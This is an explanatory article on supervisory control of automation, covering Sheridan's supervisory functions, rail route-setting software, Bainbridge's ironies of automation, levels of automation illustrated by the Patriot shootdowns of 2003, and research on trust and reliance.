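# Supervisory control of automation: monitoring, intervention and trust

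## What supervisory control is

In supervisory control, a person directs, watches and corrects a machine that itself controls a process. Pilots using autopilot work this way, as do operators of power stations and chemical plants, railway signallers whose software sets routes for trains, and software developers who let an AI agent edit files and run commands. The person, called the supervisor, works intermittently while the machine runs continuously. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the idea in the 1960s for mechanical arms in places people could not reach. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have since applied it to most kinds of automation.

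Any controlled process has a control loop, in which something measures the state of the process, compares it with the desired state, acts on the difference and measures again. A helmsman who holds a boat on course closes that loop with eyes and hands. Under supervisory control, a computer closes it through its own sensors and motors, and the person deals with the computer instead of the boat. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan (1984) drew this as two loops, one above the other. The computer reads the process and acts on it in the lower loop, while the person sends it goals and gets reports back at intervals in the upper loop. In large systems, one computer handles the exchange with the supervisor and one or more others, sometimes far away, each run a task, so a single person can supervise several machines.

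The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarise the results. The more capable the staff, the less the supervisor has to get involved. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, gives a simple mechanical example. Lift doors close automatically, and an attendant who sees a passenger about to step in presses a button to reopen them. The lift contains nothing more advanced than relays, but the example includes an automatic process, a person monitoring it and a correction.

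*Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) describes a spectrum of ways to run a robot, from manual control to supervisory control. In manual control, the user directs every motion unaided. In supervisory control, the user gives high-level commands and receives high-level feedback, and the robot needs a good deal of intelligence of its own.

Automation that nobody watches is not supervisory control. A thermostat in an empty house runs a closed control loop all winter, but no one is there to change its goal or notice that the boiler has failed. Sheridan and Hennessy hold that a supervisory system can never be completely closed in this way, because the supervisor must keep the power to set subgoals.

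A single command to a tool is harder to classify, and Sheridan and Hennessy allow two definitions of supervisory control. Under the strict one, the computer acts on new information by itself, with only a blanket authorisation from the supervisor. Under the broad one, the computer need only turn a command into many detailed actions, or a mass of data into one intelligible display, even if it gets no feedback along the way. They add that a person at a screen may be unable to tell whether the computer is getting feedback. The strict definition is more useful, because the awkward choices about when to look and when to interrupt arise only if the machine keeps acting on things the person has not seen. Supervision requires the machine to keep working while the person watches it, so sending a document to a printer, which is one order with one result, does not qualify.

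### Arms at a distance

The idea grew out of the handling of radioactive material. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, dates the first modern remote manipulators to about 1945, when Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory built arms that let an operator handle material inside a shielded "hot cell" from outside. The operator moved a master arm and a slave arm copied it, at first through tapes and cables. Electric and hydraulic drives later replaced the cables, and closed-circuit television supplied the view, so the operator could sit any distance away.

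A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the moon, so an operator on earth who moves a robotic arm there sees the result more than two and a half seconds later. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how delay affected the time people needed for a simple manipulation task. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, studied complex tasks and found that most operators adopted a "move-and-wait" routine on their own. They moved without seeing the result, stopped until the picture caught up, and moved again. This worked, and completion times could be predicted from trials without delay, but it was slow because every stop added another wait. Delay is a worse problem for force feedback because, as Sheridan notes, the loop becomes unstable when the forces on the arm return late to the hand steering it.

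Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, proposed that a computer at the remote site make limited decisions while a person supervises from a distance. The computer controls gripping, touching and stopping locally, without transmission delay, and only goals and reports travel between the two sites. The scheme is also useful over short communication links, because a grasped object can slip before a distant operator can react.

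Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, tested it without any delay, on a computer-controlled arm named SUPERMAN. Their subjects fetched and replaced a tool, took off a nut, sorted samples into buckets, worked a valve and dug soil with a shovel. They worked by four kinds of hand control and by supervisory control. In the sorting task, for example, the supervisor placed the gripper over a sample and gave a signal; the computer put the sample in the right bucket, came back and returned control. In the digging task the person chose when and where to dig and the computer did the scooping. The time for a task under supervisory control is then a sum:

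T = tᵢ + tₚ

Here tᵢ is the time the person takes to set the task up and tₚ the time the computer takes to carry it out. Supervisory control beat switches, a joystick and a master arm without force feedback. A master arm with force feedback was slightly faster, though people made more errors with it. The evidence is limited because the design called for three subjects on four of the tasks and one on the other two, and the most practised subject, with over 200 hours on such arms, was Brooks himself. Still, the result made it hard to regard supervisory control as only a remedy for delay.

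By then, the idea had also been extended to undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the tasks of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, the division of work between person and computer, and the available models of supervisory control. It also introduced a well-known scale of ten levels of automation. Poor communication was as good a reason as delay for leaving the fine work to a computer at the remote site. Brooks and Sheridan expected a machine that can act alone for short periods to suffer less when communication with the operator breaks down.

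### Five functions and three loops

Sheridan described what the person does as a cycle of five functions. Sheridan and Hennessy define them roughly as follows.

1. Plan: decide what the computer should control and when it should stop, including the subgoals on the way to the overall goal.
2. Teach (their word is "instruct"): program the plan into the computer.
3. Monitor: watch whether the automatic operation is satisfactory, and make small adjustments.
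4. Intervene: break into the automatic loop to stop one task and start another, to deal with an emergency by hand, or to do repairs.
5. Learn: take from experience whatever will make the next plan better.

The cycle contains loops of three lengths. The shortest is within monitoring, where the supervisor looks, adjusts a setting slightly and looks again almost immediately. The middle loop runs from intervening back to teaching, because a supervisor who has stopped a machine has to tell it what to do next. The longest runs from learning back to planning. Sheridan and Hennessy place normal operation in the shortest loop, minor faults and routine starts and stops in the middle one, and major faults in the longest.

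Some functions can be automated. In a nuclear power plant, electronics trigger emergency measures, such as inserting the boron rods, in response to an extreme fault. The operators do the follow-up work, and they manage less threatening failures entirely themselves.

Sheridan sometimes listed six functions instead of five. His 1984 paper has a separate step for discovering that the machine has failed or finished, and *Automation*, his essay on the future of human factors, puts diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. The extra step matters because a supervisor can look straight at a display and still have to work out that something is wrong. Other researchers have revised the list for people who supervise AI coding agents.

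Sheridan and Hennessy count small adjustments as part of monitoring, which blurs the distinction between monitoring and intervention that experimenters need. A cleaner definition of monitoring is gathering information about what the automation is doing, whether or not this leads to any action. Any act that changes what the automation does, or would have done, is then an intervention.

### The cycle in a signalling centre

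A railway signaller keeps trains apart and sets the points so that each train reaches its destination. In some British control centres, software called Automatic Route Setting has done much of this work since about 1989. It is still spreading, and Rail UK's *Better together… collaboration keeps the wheels turning… signalling success* describes its introduction at the Three Bridges centre in December 2022. The software works on top of a much older safety system, the interlocking, which prevents conflicting routes.

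*Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* (Balfe, 2010) describes software that sets routes for trains. Nora Balfe spent three years working inside Network Rail, the company that runs Britain's tracks. Each day the software downloads the timetable for its area, and when a train enters the area, the software sets the route ahead. It also keeps a list of the trains present and compares the routes they need. If two trains need the same stretch of track, or tracks that cross, at the same time, it calculates a weighted delay from factors such as the trains' priority, current lateness and onward timetable. It then sets the route for whichever train it calculates will cause the least delay.

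A signaller's planning, called regulation, involves working out the order in which trains should run to minimise disruption to the service as a whole. Signallers consider their whole control area when they do this, and sometimes the problems a choice will cause for a colleague further along the line.

Other people have already done most of the teaching here. Planners enter the timetable and programmers set the weights, and the signaller has little say over either. The signaller has only a few, rather crude ways to direct the software. They can place an electronic reminder over a signal, which stops the software from setting any route to or from it. They can take a train out of the system, after which its number turns pink on the screen and they must route it by hand. They can also enter a special timing pattern for a train that isn't in the timetable.

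Monitoring is difficult because the screens show a route only after the software has set it. The software carries out each decision immediately, so it has no plan to display and the signaller has to predict what it will do. The signaller can use a query screen, but Balfe found that its answers were not always informative, especially to someone who does not already understand how the software makes decisions.

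Operators often intervene by acting before the automation does. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018), an observational study of signallers, describes signallers who set a route before the software can, or who disable it over one section of track. Switching it off altogether is relatively rare and generally happens in extreme disruption. In a case from Balfe's thesis, one train could not move, but the software kept giving it priority while other trains waited. The signaller took the stuck train out of the system so that the others could go.

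Signallers mostly learn the software's quirks, and they learn them on the job because there is no standard training in it. One told Balfe that when empty trains come out of Kidderminster early, the software runs them straight into the station and delays trains that are on time, so that spot needs constant watching.

The middle loop is easy to see when a signaller takes a train out of automatic control and must then either route it by hand or put it back. In the long loop from learning to planning, signallers readily change their own plans, for instance by placing a reminder in advance where they know the software goes wrong. Changing the software is very expensive and requires extensive testing, so signallers work round most of the problems they complain about until a periodic upgrade.

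Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of automation*, compared the timetable software with two lower levels of automation, one that sent trains along pre-defined paths and one that left every train to the signaller. Balfe's thesis reports that in a similar comparison on a simulator, the software lowered workload and improved performance, despite the complaints about it and how little it tells the signaller.

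### Bainbridge's ironies

Supervisory control also affects the supervisor over the years. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process may increase the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. The paper has shaped the field ever since.

The argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be specified. This removes the easy parts of the job and leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, along with a duty to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

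Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without use. A practised operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with as few actions as possible, whereas a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After monitoring for long enough, a practised operator may become a novice again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people easily retrieve only what they retrieve often, and they build this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Yet operators usually take over when something is already wrong with the process. They then need to have more skill and less work than average, but are likely to have less skill and more work.

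Operators also need to know what the process is doing. Those who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for it. An operator who has to act quickly after an alarm has no time for this and must decide on very little information.

Bainbridge was equally critical of monitoring as a job. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens. And if a computer makes decisions faster than a person and considers more factors, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, even though the computer may have been installed because human judgement was not good enough. She called this "an impossible task". The most successful systems, which rarely need manual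 intervention, may therefore need the most spending on training.

The reasoning is hard to fault, but it applies most strongly to plants that run for long stretches without incident. Bainbridge grants that frequent alarms keep an operator in practice, and she suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift. She also sees no difficulty where shutting down is simple and cheap, because the machine can shut itself down.

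Signalling fits her account only partly. The software handles punctual trains well and disruption badly, which is the division of labour she warned about, and several of the signallers Balfe studied switch it off during disruption. Others rely on it most then, because it keeps one end of their area running while they deal with the other. Balfe suggests that on an ordinary day, the trains the software cannot route may even help by keeping the signaller involved in the work.

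Later writers have tended to widen Bainbridge's claim. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) use "irony" to mean a solution that increases the problem it was meant to reduce, and apply the idea to training, procedures and design as well as automation. *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) reviews her argument and concludes that the ironies remain unresolved.

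### What the supervisor has to decide

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Those operators were choosing whether to use the automation at all, whereas her ironies concern what people can no longer do well. Sheridan and Hennessy thought such choices depend on how trustworthy a system seems, whether or not that impression is accurate. In their view, a supervisor who doubts a system will spend extra time checking it, and beyond some point will prefer to do the job by hand.

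They also knew of a result that fits badly with this. Wood reported in 1982 that relatively inexperienced operators may hand a task to a computer even when readily available evidence shows that they could do it better and faster themselves. These operators might trust the computer too much, but they might also be lazy or doubt their own ability. Besides choosing whether to hand over a task, the supervisor decides how often to look at the machine, when to step in, and which of its warnings and recommendations to accept.

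## Levels of automation: how much is handed over

A supervisor can hand over anything from drawing up a shortlist to making and carrying out a whole decision, and researchers usually describe the amount as a level on a scale. Sheridan and Verplank's scale of 1978 has ten levels. The original table took up three pages and set the person's part beside the computer's, as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) recall in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. Most people know it from a condensed version, which goes roughly like this:

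1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. It cuts them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person agrees.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, then goes ahead.
7. It goes ahead, and always reports afterwards.
8. It goes ahead, and reports only if the person asks.
9. It goes ahead, and itself determines whether to report.
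10. It decides and acts alone, and takes no account of the person.

Up to level 4, the computer helps more and more with deciding what to do, but the person still has to do it. At level 5, the computer carries out an action if the person approves it, as when a coding agent asks permission to run a command. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person objects. From level 7, the person learns of an action too late to prevent it and can only deal with the results.

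At level 5 the machine acts only if the supervisor consents, and at level 6 it acts unless the supervisor vetoes. A supervisor who is paying attention and has plenty of time will get the same result either way. When the supervisor is busy, confused or slow, the machine does nothing at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6. Which level is better depends on whether a wrong action or a missed one would do more harm.

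Automation is sometimes safer when it acts without asking the operator first. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, got a warning that they were about to hit the ground and began an escape manoeuvre at once. They forgot to retract the speed brake, which they had extended earlier to descend, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, argues that a mechanism that retracted the brake by itself could have prevented the crash. Such a mechanism would have had little reason to ask the pilots first, because it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and the speed brake together.

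### Four functions, each with its own level

A single level of automation poorly describes a machine that does one part of a job alone and leaves another part entirely to the person. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split the job into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it.

Inagaki illustrates automated information acquisition and analysis with examples from the cockpit. Radar that displays everything it picks up is a low level of automated acquisition. At a higher level, the system filters information. For example, if an engine catches fire during take-off, the aircraft may delay the fire bell until it has climbed to, say, 400 feet. Automated analysis includes displays that combine the aircraft's position with a terrain database and colour the ground red, amber or green according to its height relative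 to the aircraft.

The collision-avoidance system TCAS automates the choice of manoeuvre, such as a climb, and tells the pilots to fly it. They are supposed to start within five seconds, but they may ignore the advice if they are certain it is wrong. Inagaki puts TCAS at level 4 for choosing, and also at level 4 for acting because it cannot move the aircraft's controls. The second rating is odd, since a pilot who flies the whole manoeuvre by hand seems to get no help with the acting. Sheridan and Verplank wrote their levels for decisions, and the wording does not fit physical work very well.

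The US Army's Patriot air defence system shows what the second scheme adds. Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) breaks an engagement into stages, which correspond closely to the four functions:

| Function | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Radar detects the object; the crew adds outside information | The same |
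| Analysing it | The computer classifies the object; the crew judges whether it is a hostile and valid target | The same |
| Choosing | The system fires only if the crew authorises it | The system fires unless the crew stops it |
| Acting | The missile steers itself; the crew can abort it in flight | The same |

Switching Patriot to automatic mode moves it from level 5 to level 6 on the ten-level scale. In the four-function table, only one row changes. The computer classifies the target in both modes, and the problems in 2003 began with its classifications.

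### Patriot in 2003

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on the Patriot missile system on and off since the late 1970s. By his account, its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the air is more crowded and misidentification is more likely, and early guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to it against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in each step. The apparent success persuaded the Army to rely on automatic mode.

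During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements. Nine were against ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 and killed three aircrew, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.)

The computer misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide, which was enough time to accept or reject what was on the screen but hardly enough to identify the object independently. The Army had not prepared crews to do that either. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified targets, but the Army did not include this in the training, which consisted largely of rote drills. Hawley describes a culture of reacting quickly,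 engaging early and "trusting the system without question". A crew with that training and that little time would probably have consented to an engagement about as readily as it would have let one proceed without a veto.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before anything fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This in effect added a consent step to a veto system. Then interference produced a false track that the computer classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found the F-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

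In semi-automatic mode the same order would have been harmless. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure, so he gave consent without realising it. The crew still had a veto, because they could have aborted the missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not ending the engagement. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and a case of hindsight bias. He doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had fired at an F-18.

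The Army's remedy was a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, describes it as a step back from fully automated operation. It serves the same purpose as putting launchers on standby, but without the hidden danger in the order to make them ready. This design change moved Patriot down one level on the scale, which was plainly the right correction for the F-18 case.

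The Tornado case is less clear. Consent adds little if the person giving it can rely only on the machine's classification. Hawley warns that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the rules require. Later tests partly support this, since incidents like those of 2003 kept occurring in trials of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

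Requiring consent can also delay action too long. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time for that, so the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, which Hawley attributes to luck.

Hawley blames unwarranted trust in automation for the two shootdowns, but he also insists that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. A sceptical operator who followed the drills would have behaved the same way as a trusting one, so trust by itself may explain little. Two shootdowns are too few to show how often crews err under consent and under veto.

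### What more automation does to performance

Experiments allow a fairer comparison because researchers can run the same task at several levels. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and ranked the systems within each by "degree of automation". A system counted as more automated if it worked at a higher level or took over a later function, such as choosing as well as analysing.

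The analysis then asked whether scores rose or fell with the degree of automation, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, the formula is:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated condition scored higher, and D is the number in which it scored lower. A tau of +1 means that every step up in automation raised the score, and −1 means that every step up lowered it. The averages were as follows.

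| Outcome | Studies | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (grasp of what is happening and what comes next) | 11 | −0.29 |

So more automation generally helps until it fails, and then people who have been relying on it do worse. The results in the other two rows are less consistent. Workload fell in six studies, rose in two and did not change in four. Awareness fell in five, rose in two and did not change in four. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, also describe earlier findings on partly automated driving as mixed, with some studies reporting about the same workload as in manual driving.

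Onnasch and colleagues also looked for the point on the scale where the damage begins. They found the sharpest trade-off where automation moves from analysing information to choosing the action. Six experiments crossed that line, but only two of them measured performance after a failure, with an average tau of −0.90. The researchers' explanation is that choosing an action keeps a person's understanding of the situation fresh. This is plausible, and designers have good reason to take it seriously, but the result needs testing in more experiments.

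The broader objection, which Jamieson and Skraaning raise in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, is that 14 of the 18 experiments used students, often on tasks they could learn in a few hours. They examined the other four alongside an experiment of their own, with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. In these five, the pattern largely disappears. More automation improved the routine performance of airline pilots, worsened that of military staff directing drones, and made no measurable difference in the other three. The nuclear operators' awareness improved as more of their procedures ran automatically.

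That is a fair warning against applying student results to a control room, but it does not show that experts avoid the harm when automation fails. Only one of the five studies measured a return to manual work. That study, of air traffic controllers, found no effect. The trade-off is therefore reasonably well supported for novices but mostly untested for experts.

### The case against levels

Some researchers think the idea of levels is itself the problem. Johnson and colleagues object that the scale mixes parts of the task, such as finding options and starting an action, with ways of working with someone else, such as asking for approval and reporting back. The order of the levels is also doubtful. A computer that lists options ranks below one that picks an option, but if the person can't learn the options any other way, the computer that lists them has a great deal of power over the choice.

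The rating also depends on how the task is defined. In the Urban Challenge, a race run by the US defence research agency DARPA, driverless cars had to follow a course unaided. Some could follow a road but not cope with traffic. Such a car is semi-autonomous if the task is to complete the course, but fully autonomous if the task is to drive on an empty road. Sheridan and Verplank guarded against this ambiguity by limiting their table, in its title, to "a single elemental decisive step", but later writers applied it to whole systems. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

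Johnson and colleagues mainly object that a level leaves out interdependence, which is what the person and the machine need from each other. Suppose a computer lists options and waits for the person to ask it to choose, and a designer removes the wait. The scale shows only that the machine has gained some autonomy, but the person has also lost a way of directing it and may no longer see the options it rejected. Because the level doesn't show either loss, a designer can only build the system, try it, and build another. Johnson and colleagues would start from the interdependence and design the machine as a teammate.

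Practitioners have also had difficulty using the levels. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US Federal Aviation Administration report on airlines that had written rigid levels into their policies. Pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that do not fit a scale from low to high, and several airlines dropped the levels after trying them. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone had found the levels useful, and nobody had.

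David Kaber defends levels of automation, though he accepts that the experimental results are inconsistent and wants finer-grained models. He argues that levels are handy and that designers should keep them until they have something better. He also points out that SAE, which sets standards for the car industry, adopted a six-level scale for driving automation. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a tool that predicts poorly is not very handy, and that the SAE scale leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance.

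The four-function model answers part of the criticism because it separates analysis from choice. According to Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) in *The Human Side of Automation*, its creators also advised designers to consider the automation's reliability, the consequences of failure, the effects on workload and awareness, the risk of complacency and the loss of skill when setting a level. This is sensible advice, but designers must still work out how much each consideration counts.

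The Patriot case partly supports both sides. The scale describes exactly the step from veto to consent, and Weapon Safe was a useful change that can be expressed in levels. But the F-18 was lost because a director at one post did not have in mind what the batteries at another would do with his order, and no level assigned to Patriot would have revealed that. Levels are a good way to describe a single decision, which is all that Sheridan and Verplank offered them for, but a poor summary of a whole system.

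### Who may change the level

A level describes how person and machine divide the work at a given moment. In *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, Sheridan (2011) distinguishes this division from "allocation authority", the power to change it. Two systems at level 5 can be very different to work with if only one system's operator can switch it to level 6.

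Most automation needs some switching of this kind. Inagaki gives the example of an airliner's sideways and vertical navigation. Pilots usually handle both during take-off, may hand over the vertical part in the climb, often hand over both in the cruise, and may take one back for the landing. Assigning each function permanently to the pilot or the computer would allow four possible designs, none of them practical. Engineers call such handovers trading control, as distinct from sharing control, in which the human and the computer work on a function at the same time. A Patriot operator who switches from semi-automatic to automatic is trading control to the computer.

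The machine could also have the authority to decide when to trade control. In adaptive automation, the system shifts work between person and computer according to criteria such as the person's workload or performance. This may conflict with the principle that a human should keep final authority over automation. Inagaki thinks argument alone cannot settle who should have the authority to switch, since a person may be too tired or too pressed for time to switch control well, and calls for mathematical models and experiments.

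Trust can affect what a supervisor hands over only if the supervisor can choose. British rail signallers can take a train out of their software's control but have little influence over how the software weighs delays. Patriot crews could switch modes, but the Army prescribed how to use the modes through doctrine and training, and after the F-18 shootdown the Air Force decided whether crews could fire at all.

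## Trust in automation: what it is and how it changes

The word "trust" can mean an attitude towards a machine or the act of leaving work to it, which causes a good deal of confusion. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, use it for the attitude. They define trust, in a widely used definition, as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or another person, will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose by it. A supervisor who could foresee everything a machine would do, or who lost nothing when it failed, would not need to trust it.

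Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the state of being at risk from someone else's actions. To distinguish these definitions, Lee and See used a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. They treat trust as the attitude and reliance as the behaviour.

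Suppose an operator in a dairy has an automatic controller for a pump. She has seen it hold the flow steady all week (a belief), so she trusts it (an attitude) and plans to let it run the pump for the next batch (an intention). Then the heater runs too hot as the batch arrives. Setting up the controller would take half a minute that she doesn't have, so she runs the pump by hand. The plant's log would record the same manual control if she thought the controller was useless.

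Operators who trust automation may still not rely on it, because of obstacles Lee and See mention such as lack of time or a controller that takes more effort to engage than it saves. Operators can also rely on automation they don't trust, as a sceptical Patriot operator would have done if they had followed the prescribed procedure.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the literature and found that the correlation between the two across people was on average quite low. Someone who trusts a machine more than their colleagues do will therefore not necessarily depend on it more. The same person may still depend on a machine more in weeks when they trust it more, because a correlation across people does not measure changes within one person.

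### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and has done, including how reliably it does it. Process is how the machine works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that.

A signaller might trust route-setting software because it has put trains in a sensible order all month. She might also trust it because she knows how it weighs one train's delay against another's, or what conditions its designers intended it for. A good month is little evidence of how the software will handle severe disruption. If she understands its process or purpose, she could recognise the risk before anything goes wrong.

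In trust between people, purpose means something like goodwill. Machines have no goodwill, which Lee and See regard as a real difficulty in applying research on human relationships to automation. They answer that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and that people may also attribute motives to it, especially if it talks.

People infer one basis for trust from another. They take good results as a sign that the algorithm is sound, and if they understand the algorithm, they can estimate what results to expect. Trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and can be fragile when it has only one. The evidence for this comes mostly from studies of trust between people, but this difference would explain why trust in automation only sometimes survives a failure.

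### How well trust fits the machine

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the automation's capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They add two finer measures, resolution and specificity.

Resolution is how much trust changes when the automation's capability changes. A supervisor might rate her trust in three controllers at 78, 80 and 82 out of 100 when they succeed in 60, 80 and 99 per cent of cases. Her trust is about right on average, but its resolution is poor because it barely differs between the worst controller and the best.

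Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular time. With high functional specificity, a person can trust a radar's tracking while doubting its classifications. With high temporal specificity, their trust follows the machine's capability from moment to moment, for instance as the weather changes. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, found that functional specificity has limits. Operators who came to distrust one function of an automatic component also trusted its other function less, but their distrust did not spread to an independent component in the same plant.

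Calibration, the match between trust and a machine's capability, is easier to define than to check. Capability can be measured as a percentage of successes, but trust is an attitude, and there is no set success rate that a trust rating of 70 out of 100 should correspond to. Experimenters can therefore show that trust rises and falls with capability much more easily than they can show that someone trusts a machine the right amount.

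Poorly calibrated trust can lead people to rely on automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call over-reliance "misuse" and neglect or underuse "disuse". The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a well-known case of misuse. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

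Lee and See illustrate disuse with paper mills described by Shoshana Zuboff in 1988, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. Zuboff also quotes an operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and who felt uncomfortable away from those signs. He was uneasy because he had lost the evidence he used to rely on, not because the automation had failed.

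Misuse and disuse are behaviours, so a case of either does not show how much the people involved trusted the automation. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* may have trusted the navigation system too much, or they may have seen nothing that made them check it. Parasuraman and Riley also blame designers and managers, and call it abuse when they automate without due regard for the effect on people's performance. Bainbridge similarly complains that operators are left with whatever tasks the designer could not automate.

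### Measuring trust

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it. In one common method, an operator rates their trust in a pump, for example, by marking a point on a 100-millimetre line between "none at all" and "extremely high". Other questionnaires combine a dozen or more answers into one score.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, object that most studies ask people about their trust only once, usually at the end. Two people may then give the same answer even though one's trust has been rising and the other's falling. Asking more often solves this but interrupts the work, and an operator dealing with an emergency, when trust may matter most, has no time for a questionnaire.

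Other ways of measuring trust have their own problems. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) lists several measures, including whether and for how long people use the automation, where they look, electrical brain activity and skin conductance. Sensors don't interrupt anyone, but what their readings mean depends heavily on the task. Measuring trust by use is worse, at least for anyone who wants to know whether trust explains use, because the two will match whether or not it does.

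### The dispute over how trust grows

In 1994 Bonnie Muir proposed that trust in a machine grows in the same way as trust in a partner. She took the idea from Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, psychologists who studied close relationships. At first, trust depends on predictability, which is whether the partner acts consistently. Later it depends on dependability, a more general judgement that the partner can be counted on. Finally it depends on faith, the confidence that the partner can also be counted on in situations that have not arisen yet.

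Muir and Moray tested this with a simulated plant for pasteurising milk. Milk passes from a vat through a pump to a heater, and the operator has to pasteurise as much of it as possible. Milk that leaves the heater between 70 and 85°C counts as output. Cooler milk goes round again, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator controls the heating by hand and can run the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

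The operators rated the pump's predictability, its dependability, their faith in it and their overall trust in it. Muir and Moray looked at which of the first three ratings best predicted overall trust at each stage. Faith was the best predictor at first, then dependability, then predictability, the reverse of the order Muir had expected.

Lee and See explain the reversal by arguing that these are not stages. They match the three ratings to purpose, process and performance, and argue that people base their trust on whichever kind of information they have. A new partner comes with no statement of purpose, so people start from what the partner does. A new machine often comes with a written description of what it is for, as Muir and Moray's did, but no record of performance. Operators therefore begin by trusting its purpose, and learn how dependable and predictable it is as they use it.

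This solution depended on a result that a later study did not reproduce. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the experiment on a reprogrammed version of the plant and found neither order. Instead, dependability was the best predictor throughout.

In Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), twelve male students in Japan trained for at least eight sessions and then ran the plant under nine conditions, with different errors in how the pump behaved and in what the display showed. Three let the plant crash, which left nine to analyse. The table shows the share of the variation in overall trust that each rating accounted for on its own.

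| Point in the experiment | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of the automatic pump | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| After the first training session | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| After the last training session | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
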